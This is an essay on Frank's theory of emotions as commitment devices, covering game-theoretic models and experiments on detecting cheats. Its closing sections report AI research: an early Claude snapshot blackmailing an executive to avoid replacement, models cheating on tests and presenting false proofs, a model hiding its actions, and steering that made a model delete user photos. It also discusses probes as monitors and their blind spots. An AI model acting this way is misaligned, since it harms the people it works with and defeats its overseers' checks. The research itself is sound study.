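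A stag hunt shows how this can happen. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, one who goes after it alone gets 0, and anyone who hunts hares gets 3. At first, everyone hunts hares. Then a few mutants appear who hunt a stag together when they recognize each other and otherwise hunt hares. If recognition works in 1 percent of their meetings, they average 3.01 with each other and 3 with everyone else. They never do worse than the rest of the population and sometimes do slightly better.

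The mutants in this example seldom recognize each other, but they are always right when they do. Real signs of character are more like the opposite, since we can nearly always see a face but learn only a little from it. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if the signal about the other player's preferences is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable, no matter how often players receive the signal. (An equilibrium is strict if anyone who changed their choice alone would do worse.) In the stag hunt, if 1 percent of people are mutants and they smile only slightly more than others, someone who smiles still has only about a 1 percent chance of being a mutant, so nobody should risk hunting a stag with them. An occasional unmistakable sign is therefore better than a constant faint one at helping a few honest people get started in a dishonest world.

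Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, study what mix of preferences a population will end up with over time, rather than whether a given mix is stable. They find simple conditions for working this out in a wide class of games, and apply them to overconfidence and to preferences that depend on how well other people do. Their method also works when people see each other's preferences imperfectly.

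Two competing sellers can illustrate how a bias might survive in such a world, although the example isn't theirs. Each decides how many units to bring to market, units cost nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units. If both sellers are realistic, each brings 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. An overconfident seller might instead think the price will be 15 minus the total. If her rival knows this, he expects her to bring more and cuts back to 3 units. She brings 6, the price is 3, and she earns 18 to his 9. If he doesn't know, he brings 4 and she brings 5.5, so the price falls to 2.5 and she earns only 13.75. Her overconfidence raises her average earnings above 16 if he notices it more than about 53 percent of the time.

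A smaller bias can benefit her even if others notice it less often. If she thinks the price will be 12.25 minus the total, she gains about 0.32 when her rival notices and loses less than 0.02 when he doesn't. She therefore gains on average even if he notices only one time in ten. She loses very little from a small departure from realistic beliefs, but it has a larger effect on her rival's choice when he notices it. Selection can therefore favor a slight bias even when others rarely notice it.

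In Frank's prisoner's dilemma, guilt worth less than 2 doesn't change anyone's choice, so a small amount of it gives a partner no reason to behave differently. The argument for small biases applies better when people choose how much to contribute than when they can only cooperate or cheat.

The example of the sellers also shows how little we can learn about faking from these models. If the rival wrongly believes that she is overconfident, he still cuts back to 3 units. She can then bring 4.5 units, the best response for a realistic seller, and earn 20.25. That is more than she would earn if she were really overconfident, just as someone who fakes a conscience does better than someone who has one.

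### When seeing is costly, and when people can hide

In the models above, the modeler decides how well people can see each other's preferences. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, point out that detection and concealment should both be products of evolution. They quote the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who write that "we cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible." Robson and Samuelson argue that an explanation is incomplete until preferences, their signs and people's reactions to those signs all evolve within the same model.

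Heller and Mohlin mention a model by Gauer and Kuzmics in which each player can choose whether to make a mental effort to discover the other's preferences. The trustor in the trust game could face a similar choice. He gets 3 euros by keeping his money, 4 by trusting a bound trustee and 0 by trusting a selfish one. Suppose he can pay *c* euros to find out for certain which kind he faces. If a share *q* of trustees is bound, checking earns him 3 + *q* − *c* on average. This is better than keeping his money if *q* is above *c*, and better than trusting blindly if *q* is below 1 − *c*/3.

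If checking costs 30 cents, he therefore checks when between 30 and 90 percent of trustees are bound. Only bound trustees then get any money, so their share grows. Above 90 percent he trusts everyone without checking, selfish trustees keep 6 euros, and the bound share falls again. Below 30 percent he doesn't check, so bound trustees gain nothing from being bound. If checking costs more than 75 cents, it is never worthwhile. As in Frank's model, cheats survive because checking for them costs something.

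Heller and Mohlin's own model adds deception. Each person has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels require more resources. When two people meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences perfectly and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If the deception fails, or if both people have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium given those preferences.

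Heller and Mohlin find that in almost all games, only efficient outcomes can be stable, even when deception is easy and its cost is low. Whether an efficient outcome is stable depends on how the gain from deviating compares with the effective cost of deception. In Frank's prisoner's dilemma the gain is 2, because someone who cheats a cooperator gets 6 instead of 4. Each level of sophistication has a cost and a chance of deceiving a person at the lowest level, and the effective cost is the smallest ratio of the first to the second. Under a mild condition, which the prisoner's dilemma meets, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from deviating is smaller than this effective cost.

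Suppose that a low level of sophistication costs 0.5 and deceives naive people 20 percent of the time, while a higher level costs 1 and deceives them 60 percent of the time. The ratios of cost to success rate are 2.5 and 1.67, so the effective cost of deception is the lower one, 1.67. Cooperation is not stable because this is less than 2, the gain from a successful deception. Someone at the higher level can gain 2 in 60 percent of encounters, or 1.2 on average, at a cost of 1. If that level cost 1.5 instead, both ratios would be 2.5 and cooperation could last.

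The deceiver in this calculation is more dangerous than the mimic in Frank's model. A mimic who fails a check can pair only with other cheats. A deceiver who sees that he can't fool someone can cooperate with them and still get a payoff of 4, so he risks only the amount his sophistication subtracts from that payoff. If that amount is close to zero, he can disrupt cooperation even if he seldom deceives anyone.

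A low cost of deception does not lead to universal defection in this model, because two people at the same level always see each other's preferences. In a population of defectors, a few mutants at the same level as their neighbors could recognize each other, cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else, which would make them slightly richer than the rest. If the effective cost of deception is below 2, neither universal cooperation nor universal defection is stable in Frank's game, and the population has no stable state.

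This result depends on the assumption that equally sophisticated people can't deceive each other. Heller and Mohlin also use a single number for the ability to deceive and the ability to detect deception, because people who are good at one are likely to be good at the other. They leave more general cases to later research. A population of people who were very good at faking sympathy, but no better than anyone else at spotting a fake, might be unable to cooperate even with each other.

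The model puts the red-beard explanation in a more useful form, in which faking the sign has to be difficult but not impossible. If one emotion produces both the sign and the act, the sign should be hard to fake. That difficulty only has to outweigh what people can gain by cheating, so the same faces might support honesty about a lost $100 but not about a lost $50,000.

### Believing one's own promises

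The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves partly to deceive others better. Someone who knows he is lying may give himself away through nervousness or the effort of keeping his story straight. He avoids both problems if he believes what he says.

Self-deception gives a cheat a way around the link between feeling and sign. Each time he makes a deal, a man might feel real sympathy for his partner and fully expect to keep his word, and his face shows it. When the time comes to keep it, he notices that the partner drives a hard bargain, or that circumstances have changed, and finds that he no longer feels obliged. He doesn't need a mutation that separates sympathy from its expression, because his sympathy is real when he makes the deal but fades before he has to act on it.

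A self-deceiver gives up some of the gains from cheating, because a person who sincerely means to keep his promises will probably keep some of them. Suppose that, in Frank's model, he passes every check and keeps half his promises. He gets 4 when he keeps a promise and 6 when he breaks one, for an average of 5. A deliberate liar who passes half the time averages 4, and would have to pass three quarters of the time to do as well. The advantage of self-deception grows as deliberate lies become harder to hide.

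Even a perfect detector of insincerity would miss someone who means to keep an agreement when he makes it but later breaks it, so Gauthier's advice to become better at detecting insincerity wouldn't help against him. A partner who remembered how his earlier deals ended could still catch him, but that relies on reputation, and Frank's theory is about cases where reputation can't help.

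## How well do people read one another's dispositions?

Frank's and Gauthier's arguments both require people to read each other with some accuracy, and Gauthier's condition gives a minimum accuracy that can be tested. With Frank's payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0, constrained maximizers do better than straightforward maximizers only if people are right more than two thirds of the time, and the required accuracy rises as straightforward maximizers become more common. Experimenters have measured this accuracy by letting strangers talk and then asking them to predict what the others will do.

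### Strangers who talk before they play

Frank ran the classic experiment of this kind with Gilovich and Regan in 1993. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, describe it, add three similar studies of their own, and pool the results with those of two other replications. In the original, 99 students who had not met talked for 30 minutes in groups of three. They knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. They could make non-binding promises to cooperate. Two cooperators got $2 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one player defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. The students made 198 predictions about whether their partners would cooperate, and did better than chance.

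Accuracy by chance can be high in these experiments. If three quarters of players cooperate, someone who always predicts cooperation is right 75 percent of the time without reading anyone. In Sparks and colleagues' first study, players who already knew each other predicted correctly 70 percent of the time, below the 74.5 percent expected by chance.

Sparks and colleagues therefore measure accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that the player predicts it from someone who defects. A ratio of 1 means the predictions contain no information. If people read cooperators and defectors equally well, with accuracy *a*, the odds ratio is [*a*/(1 − *a*)]². Gauthier's *p*/*q* is then the square root of the odds ratio. With Frank's payoffs, *p*/*q* must always exceed 2, so the odds ratio must exceed 4.

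The two other replications are by Brosig (2002), with 143 people, and by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012), with 158. In both, people talked in pairs for 10 minutes. The table shows accuracies converted from the odds ratios that Sparks and colleagues report, alongside the lowest accuracy that would satisfy Gauthier's condition in each game.

| Experiment | Conversation | Odds ratio | Implied accuracy | Required accuracy |
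|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | Pairs, 10 minutes | 2.58 | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| Sparks and colleagues, first study | Groups of 3 or 4, 25 minutes | 0.90 | 48.7% | 66.7% |
| Second study | Groups of 3, 30 minutes | 2.19 | 59.7% | 76.9% |
| Third study | Groups of 2 or 3, 10 to 20 minutes | 4.00 | 66.7% | 76.9% |
| All six experiments pooled | | 2.19 | 59.7% | 66.7% or more |

The required accuracy is higher in the second and third studies because their payoffs of 4, 2.25, 1.50 and 0 Canadian dollars made cooperation less rewarding compared with cheating. The other four experiments used payoffs that match Frank's after rescaling.

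People can therefore read each other, but not well enough. The 95 percent confidence interval for the pooled odds ratio is 1.34 to 3.57, or about 54 to 65 percent accuracy, so even the upper end is below two thirds. Results also vary more between experiments than chance would explain, so people may read each other much better in some settings than in others. Sparks and colleagues note that the only study that found no sign of accuracy had the largest groups.

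### What 60 percent accuracy is good for

Suppose three quarters of people are constrained maximizers and everyone reads others' dispositions with 60 percent accuracy. With the payoffs of $6, $4, $2 and $0 that Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt used, constrained maximizers would average $2.42 by Gauthier's formula and straightforward maximizers would average $2.72.

Real players may do slightly worse than this because they predicted cooperation too often. Someone with the pooled odds ratio who trusts 80 percent of cooperators also trusts about 65 percent of defectors, so *p*/*q* is only 1.24.

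Trusting more selectively would help. In the earlier noisy-marker example, an accuracy of 60 percent corresponds to average scores of about 60 for honest people and 55 for dishonest ones. If people trusted only those who scored above 70, they would accept 16 percent of constrained maximizers and 7 percent of straightforward ones, which satisfies the condition if more than about three quarters of people are constrained. But two constrained maximizers would then recognize each other in only one meeting in 40. Sparks and colleagues found some evidence that players were more confident when they were right, so people may be able to pick out the clearer cases.

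An accuracy of 60 percent is enough for some deals. If half the population is constrained, this accuracy satisfies Gauthier's condition when each player gains more than two thirds of the difference between the best and worst payoffs by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. At the same accuracy, Parfit's hitchhiker is better off as someone who would pay if the ride costs less than a third of what rescue is worth to him.

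A reading can also be accurate enough to help the reader but not accurate enough to make honesty more profitable than selfishness. In the trust game, a trustor with 60 percent accuracy should act on his reading of a trustee's face if between 67 and 82 percent of trustees are bound to return 4 euros. A bound trustee is then trusted 60 percent of the time and gets 2 euros each time, an average of 1.20. A selfish one is trusted 40 percent of the time and gets 6 euros each time, an average of 2.40. Bound trustees would earn more than selfish ones only if the trustor's accuracy were above 75 percent.

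The players in these experiments had known each other for half an hour at most, while Frank's question about the lost envelope is about friends. Brosig also tested a few pairs who already knew each other, and all of their predictions were correct, but acquaintances in Sparks and colleagues' first study did no better than chance. The temptations were also small. A player in the 1993 experiment gave up only $1 by not cheating a cooperator, so the results provide little evidence about whether people can tell who would return $1,000.

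### Reading a plan, or a person

In all six experiments, players knew while they were talking that a game would follow. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), they did not. The researchers recruited 105 students for a study of small talk and had them chat for 10 minutes in groups of three same-sex strangers. They then announced a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of $9, $6, $3 and $0. After choosing, players earned $1 for each correct guess about how the others had treated them. They got 109 of 206 guesses right, when chance would have given 108. Since 136 of the 206 choices were cooperative, they would have earned more by always guessing cooperation.

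Players may be easier to read when they know about the game, because they can form a plan and make promises, and their partners can judge whether the promises are sincere. Manson and colleagues call this detecting liars rather than detecting defectors. Players making small talk before they know about the game have no plan yet, so their partners can read only their settled tendencies. Frank's and Gauthier's accounts depend on people being able to read those tendencies.

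The students in the small talk experiment had tendencies that others could have detected. More than 90 percent of them treated both partners the same way. Those who had grown up in wealthier areas cooperated more, and those who scored higher on a measure of callousness and manipulation were more likely to defect on partners who had often interrupted them. But players' guesses didn't follow these patterns, and 87 percent of them matched what the guesser had just done to that person. With the guesser's own choice held constant, players expected more cooperation from partners who scored higher on callousness and manipulation. Manson and colleagues take this as support for the view that psychopaths are convincingly charming, which would make them good mimics.

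Players chose before they guessed, so some who defected may have guessed that their partner had too, to feel better about their own choice. People who only watched the conversations on video had no such motive. Viewers who learned about the game after watching got 228 of 409 guesses right, compared with 210 expected by chance, a difference just short of statistical significance. Their advantage came entirely from guesses about people of the opposite sex, a pattern the researchers had not predicted. Viewers who knew about the game in advance did no better than chance.

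Two other experiments with a surprise game had more positive results, according to Manson and colleagues. DeSteno and colleagues (2012) found that strangers predicted each other better after talking face to face than after chatting online. Kikuchi and colleagues (1997) found accurate predictions only among people who were generally trusting. People may therefore be able to read dispositions to some extent, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they can read plans.

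A correct prediction after a conversation may not come from reading the other person's disposition. Most people in these games cooperate if they expect their partner to, so two people who get on well may each decide to cooperate, expect the same from the other, and be right. They would have reached an understanding without discovering what the other was like beforehand. This would still help conditional cooperators, but it wouldn't help them recognize a likeable cheat.

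### Smiles, gestures and photographs

Facial expressions are one cue people could use to read each other. Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt found that players who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep their word than players who showed contempt. This was true whether or not the smile was a Duchenne smile, which also involves the muscles around the eyes and is usually thought harder to fake. The finding fits poorly with Frank's theory, since a smile anyone can fake should not stay a reliable sign of honesty for long.

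DeSteno and colleagues found a set of four gestures that went with less generous behavior: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching one's hands and touching one's face. People also expected less generosity from a humanoid robot when it made these gestures than when it made other ones. Manson and colleagues got the coding instructions from DeSteno and applied them to their own videos of students. Students who made these gestures more often were no more likely to defect, and their partners were no more likely to expect them to defect.

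Photographs provide better evidence of a lasting disposition, because they can't show a plan or a promise. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite a study by van Leeuwen and colleagues in which people looked at pictures taken before a simple ultimatum game and guessed, with better than chance accuracy, who had rejected an unfair offer. But Sparks and colleagues think that people generally predict strangers' choices less accurately from pictures or video than after meeting them.

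Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that detection of a visible temper doesn't have to be perfect, as long as committed responders sometimes get a better offer. But committed responders also lose money when they are misread, because they reject the low offer they get. Suppose proposers dividing 4 euros offer 2 to anyone who looks likely to reject a lower offer, and 1 to everyone else, and that they read responders correctly with probability *a*. A committed responder gets 2 euros if she is read correctly and nothing if she isn't, an average of 2*a*. An uncommitted one gets 1 euro if she is read correctly and 2 if she isn't, an average of 2 − *a*. The committed responder does better only if *a* is above two thirds. At 60 percent accuracy, she averages 1.20 euros and the uncommitted one 1.40.

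### Do people behave as if they were bound?

Frank's theory also works only if the feelings change what people do. Akdeniz and van Veelen compare commitment with other explanations for how people behave in experiments. Many of the other explanations start with altruism that evolved in prisoner's dilemmas, for example because people often dealt with relatives. People with this kind of altruism place a fixed value on another person's gains, regardless of how that person has behaved. This can't explain why someone would reject 1 euro in the ultimatum game, since rejection leaves both players worse off.

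Responders reject an unequal offer less often when a computer generated it or when the proposer's only alternative was even more unequal. Economists often explain rejections by inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, but that alone can't explain this difference, because the division of money is the same in each case. Commitment explains it, because the threat of rejection can't influence a computer or a proposer who had nothing better to offer.

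In a trust game experiment by Cox, trustees returned more money when the trustor had chosen to send it than when the experimenters had given them the same amounts to divide.

One result that fits less neatly is that some responders reject unfair offers even when they lose their own share and the proposer keeps theirs. Akdeniz and van Veelen treat this as evidence against inequity aversion, since rejection makes the outcome more unequal. But rejection is also useless as a threat when the proposer loses nothing. The behavior looks more like anger that people can't switch off when it serves no purpose, which is consistent with Frank's account.

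Another explanation is that groups with efficient norms did better, so people learned to enforce such norms. In an experiment by Kagel and colleagues, players divided chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. Under an efficient norm, proposers would give more chips when each chip was worth more to the responder, but they gave fewer.

People also seem to bind themselves by making promises. Ellingsen and Johannesson had one player decide whether to invest 60 kronor, which would grow to 100 if invested. A second player then proposed how to split the 100, and the investor could accept or reject the split. A selfish second player would offer almost nothing, so a selfish investor would keep the 60. When investors could threaten to reject low offers, offers rose and more people invested. Promises by the second players worked even better, and the players who made them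 kept them.

*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2023) compares evolutionary models with the lowest offers that people in experiments are willing to accept. It finds that the data don't fit any model in which rejecting an offer brings no benefit, including those that treat rejections as mistakes that do too little harm for selection to remove them quickly. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude only that the data do not rule out explanations based on commitment, not that the data confirm them.

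The main alternative explanation is that people treat a one-off game as if they might meet again. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt this because people in experiments adjust their behavior quite accurately to the probability of another round. Sparks and colleagues are more sympathetic, noting that even pictures of eyes can make anonymous players more cooperative and that several minutes of conversation with someone from the same university could have a similar effect. If they are right, some players in the prediction experiments cooperated out of prudence, and those who correctly predicted this cooperation were not detecting a conscience.

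Responders in the ultimatum game seem to reject offers partly, but not only, to build a reputation. In an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, responders demanded more when proposers could see which offers they had accepted in the past, but they still refused some positive offers when nobody could see their record. Rejection rates also vary between societies. Subjects in rich Western countries reject more offers than people in almost any of the 15 small-scale societies studied, though Akdeniz and van Veelen regard most of these differences as matters of degree.

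This evidence shows that people act against their immediate interests roughly as the commitment theory predicts, but not that feelings make them do it. *Predictable and predictive emotions* reports an experiment that asked 458 people about their feelings. Each trustee made a nonbinding promise to return some amount between $0 and $20. The investor could end the game and take $5, or let the trustee divide $20. Afterwards both players rated 20 emotional states, including guilt and anger, and then learned that they would play again with the same partner. Their emotions depended predictably on what had happened, and predicted which trustees would apologize and which investors would trust again. But a trustee who apologizes has already broken the promise, while Frank's theory requires the thought of feeling guilty to stop someone from cheating in the first place.

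### Commitments that nobody has to read in a face

If strangers can't read each other well enough, people may have found other ways to show commitment. Khan (2025), in *A commitment account of norm externalisation*, proposes that they do so by stating moral norms in public. People experience an externalised norm as coming from outside them and applying to everyone, whatever their group. "Stealing is wrong" is such a norm, while a rule that members of a tribe must attend a dance is not.

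In Khan's example, Sandy tells Betty that it was terrible of Danny to leave his infant home alone. Since the norm applies to everyone, Sandy has also told Betty how she will treat her own children. If Sandy then leaves her own infant alone, Betty will see her as a hypocrite and may avoid her. The remark therefore changes what Betty expects of Sandy and gives Sandy a reason to meet that expectation.

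Khan illustrates the effect with a stag hunt in which two players get 3 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 2. Breaking a commitment to hunt stag lowers a player's payoff by 2. Hunting hare then gives a committed player 0 if the other hunts stag and −1 if the other hunts hare, so she does better by hunting stag in either case.

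For this to work, people have to punish an offender more severely if the offender had spoken up for the norm. Khan cites experiments by Jordan and colleagues in which people judged hypocrites more harshly than others who did the same thing without having condemned it. Participants were more lenient toward those who condemned a fault but admitted that they sometimes committed it, which suggests that participants objected to the hypocrites' false signal. People who condemned a fault also made a better impression than people who simply said they didn't have it.

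Betty doesn't have to read Sandy's disposition. Sandy may not even believe in the norm, as long as Betty thinks she does and would avoid her for breaking it. Betty then doesn't need two-thirds accuracy, but Sandy's reason to follow the norm again depends on her reputation. A norm that Sandy has stated in public gives her no reason to return a lost envelope if nobody will ever know she found it.

According to Khan, human commitments began with shared activities such as hunting in groups and later came to include promises. Norms that apply to everyone became useful as groups grew, because people increasingly met strangers whose customs and social roles they didn't know. But news of a broken commitment, which would reach most of the offender's next partners in a village, may reach none of them in a city. In Frank's prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 2 by cheating a cooperator and loses 2 for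 each later cooperative deal he misses as a result. If he has ten such deals ahead of him, cheating is a mistake as long as more than one in ten of those partners hears about it and refuses to deal with him.

Khan therefore gives feelings a larger role again in big societies, where guilt and shame can hold people to norms when reputation is too weak. If so, public norms did not replace the emotions Frank described. Strangers can now hear what someone claims to believe, but they still have to judge whether that person would feel guilty about ignoring those beliefs.

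## What can developers read in a model, and does it govern behavior?

An AI developer can record a model's internal state while the model is working, change that state, and observe what the model does next, whereas a stranger has to judge someone's conscience from the outside after at most half an hour of talk. So far, researchers have found internal patterns that influence a model's choices, but little that resembles a conscience.

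### How a reading is made

Researchers start with texts they have labeled, such as stories about desperate characters and stories about other emotions. They run the model on each text and record its activations at one layer, which is one of the network's processing stages. They then look for the direction in which the two groups of activations differ.

Suppose a state had only two numbers instead of thousands. If states average (4, 3) on the desperate stories and (1, −1) on all the stories, the difference is (3, 4). Scaled to a length of 1, the direction is (0.6, 0.8). To score a new text with state (2, 1), researchers multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The desperate stories average 4.8 on this scale and all the stories average −0.2. A probe with its cutoff halfway between them, at 2.3, would therefore not classify the new text as desperate.

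For many probes, researchers instead find the direction by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no answer. Either way, they have to test the probe on a different kind of text, because it may be detecting an accidental feature of the original texts, such as their length.

Steering uses the same direction to change the state. Adding (0.6, 0.8) to the state (2, 1) raises its score from 2 to 3. Researchers do this while the model is reading or writing, and compare its behavior with its behavior when they add nothing or add a random direction. If only the chosen direction makes the model act like a desperate character, that direction can influence behavior.

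### Predicting an act and helping to cause it

A probe can predict a model's behavior even if changing what it reads would not change that behavior, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm but pushing the needle down doesn't make it rain. The probe also may not measure what its makers think it does.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an example of a probe that is trained to detect truth but may detect instructions instead. If the model is instructed to answer correctly in all the training texts, the true answer is always the instructed one, so the labels don't distinguish the two. When the instructions later call for a lie, the probe may rate the lie as true. A probe that ranks true statements above false ones only 37 percent of the time on these later texts looks like a broken truth detector, but it is a mediocre detector of instructions, because it ranks the instructed answer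 above the alternative 63 percent of the time.

Steering provides better evidence of a cause. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) took a direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had extracted from descriptions of pain and added it to the state of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model. The model could then either delete the user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 percent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 percent when Ferrara instead added a sadness direction of the same length.

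But steering only shows what happens when researchers change a model's internal activity. They may change it more than any ordinary situation would, or the pattern they induce may seldom appear when the model has a real choice. Frank's theory requires a state that arises without outside intervention, changes the choice, and is visible to others beforehand.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

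In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such states in the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. They recorded its activations on every story from the 50th token onward (a token is a word or part of a word), since the emotion should be clear by then. They averaged these activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the patterns that varied most in emotionally neutral conversations. This gave them an "emotion vector" for each word.

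These vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user says he has taken Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes. As the dose becomes dangerous, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less so. The vectors also relate to one another roughly as human emotions do. The main dimension along which they differ has a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because they think a simple analysis of the stories, or even of the emotion words, might show something similar.

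They then tested whether the vectors affect what the model prefers. They had it choose between every pair from a list of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity the model had chosen half the time would be chosen 77 percent of the time after the first change and 15 percent after the second. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector had predicted preferences without steering. The same patterns therefore help cause the model's stated preferences as well as predict them.

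The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, no matter whose it is. While the model reads a user's message, they mostly reflect the user's emotions, and just before it replies they shift to the emotional tone of the reply. Their activity at that point correlates at 0.87 with their activity during the reply, compared with 0.59 for their activity at the end of the user's message. When the model writes a story, they temporarily track the character's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of persistent neural activity that encodes the assistant's own emotional state, although the model can draw on its states from earlier in the conversation.

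### Steering toward blackmail

In the study's best-known experiment, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that an early snapshot of the model resorted to blackmail 22 percent of the time in scenarios like this. Anthropic never released that snapshot and says the released version rarely does this.

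The "desperate" vector became more active as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when the model resumed writing ordinary emails. Steering with "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering with "calm" made it less common. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that increasing "desperate" and reducing "calm" together raised the blackmail rate to 72 percent, while steering the opposite way reduced it to 0. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the same figures but attributes the 72 percent to "desperate" alone and the 0 to "calm" alone.

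Because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the same model. *Gemotions*, an informal replication on the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B, found effects in the same direction:

| Steering in *Gemotions* | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Add "calm" | 82% |
| None | 86% |
| Add "desperate" | 89% |
| Subtract "calm" | 91% |

A rate that starts at 86 percent can't rise far, so comparing odds is fairer. Going from 22 to 72 percent multiplies the odds of blackmail by about nine, while going from 86 to 91 percent multiplies them by only 1.6. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* also reports that steering changed behavior in much smaller models, so emotion steering isn't unique to Claude, though the size of its effect may be.

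Results for two other vectors also bear on Frank's theory. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had become less hesitant.

Anthropic found a similar pattern when it gave the model programming tasks that it could complete only by cheating on the tests. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failed attempt and less active once a cheat passed the tests. Steering toward "desperate" increased cheating about as much as steering away from "calm" did. Steering away from "calm" also produced outbursts in capital letters in the model's written reasoning, while under steering toward "desperate" the reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical even though the model was cheating.

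A model's written reasoning is its closest equivalent to a human face, and in those cases it showed no sign of desperation. A probe for "desperate" would still have detected the underlying state. Developers can also test directly whether that state contributes to the act. In humans, this link is a necessary assumption of the common-cause defense of Frank.

### Emotions, learned concepts or situations?

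Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say that they don't imply any feeling. Goldenberg and Gross think even this name is too strong, because an emotion reorganizes how a person processes things. Someone who is afraid pays attention to fewer things, decides faster and gets ready to act, and these changes last until the danger has passed. Claude goes through the same fixed sequence of computations for each token whether or not the "afraid" vector is active. They conclude that Claude has learned concepts of emotions, which affect its output in the same way as anything else in the context.

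Goldenberg and Gross may understate how much an emotion vector could change a model's processing. In networks of this type, the activations determine which earlier words the model attends to, so an emotion vector might narrow the model's attention even though the sequence of computations stays the same. Goldenberg and Gross don't measure this.

Goldenberg and Gross also argue that the consistency of the vectors counts against calling them emotions, because brain imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion. But consistency helps someone trying to read a model, since a sign that looked different each time would be hard to recognize. Frank's argument requires something that makes cheating less attractive at the right moment, but it doesn't have to meet all of Goldenberg and Gross's criteria for an emotion. A learned concept could make cheating less attractive if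 it influenced the choice enough.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the vectors may instead track situations, such as having few options left or expecting someone to check the work. People describe these situations in emotional language, so a pattern for "running out of options" would look like desperation. Peiris points out that the "desperate" vector becomes less active when a model finds a way to cheat, even though it hasn't solved the problem. In one case, the vector's activity fell once the model had settled on a trivial approach to an unprovable theorem, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" became more active as the model presented an incorrect proof.

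Most of Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic analyzed episodes in which that model hid what it was doing, but used other tools and did not report the emotion vectors. Peiris suggests applying the emotion probes to the same episodes. If the vectors are flat while the model is concealing something, a developer who monitors emotions will miss one of the behaviors that matter most. A developer can use a reading without knowing whether it reflects an emotion or a situation, but does need to know which kinds of cheating it detects.

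### Is there anything that binds?

Frank's honest trustee has a lasting tendency to feel guilty when she considers keeping the money, and the guilt outweighs what she would gain. She doesn't have to feel guilty all the time, so the fact that Claude's emotion vectors are active only briefly doesn't by itself rule them out as commitment devices. A model's weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, so if a restraining pattern appeared whenever the model could cheat, that tendency would be as lasting as the trustee's.

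Some experiments suggest that emotion representations can restrain a model. The "nervous" representation seems to reduce blackmail. According to Peiris, steering Mythos Preview with negative emotions made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, while positive emotions had the opposite effect. This is roughly what we would expect from Frank's view that guilt makes selfish choices less attractive. But "perfectionist", which is a personality trait and not an emotion, had the same effect as "paranoia", so caution alone may explain the restraint.

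"Desperate" is also a negative emotion, but it makes the model more likely to break rules. It becomes active when the model is in trouble, which is also when breaking a rule would help it most. A person whose conscience weakened under pressure would be a poor partner in the deals where Frank thinks a conscience is most useful. A more direct test would use the "guilty" vector, one of the 171. If it becomes active when the model could break a promise, and suppressing it makes the model break more promises, it would serve part of guilt's function. Researchers could then raise the gain from cheating to see how much temptation it can outweigh. Anthropic's summary gives blackmail results for "desperate", "calm", "anger" and "nervous", but not for "guilty".

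Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that emotion vectors influence behavior but argues that they don't amount to character. For Zare, character requires something at stake for the system itself, a history that changes it, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. Frank's argument doesn't need all of this, but does need the stability that Zare finds missing. Zare cites Kovač and colleagues, who found that the values models expressed became less stable as conversations got longer, and Chen and colleagues, who changed a model's character traits by steering.

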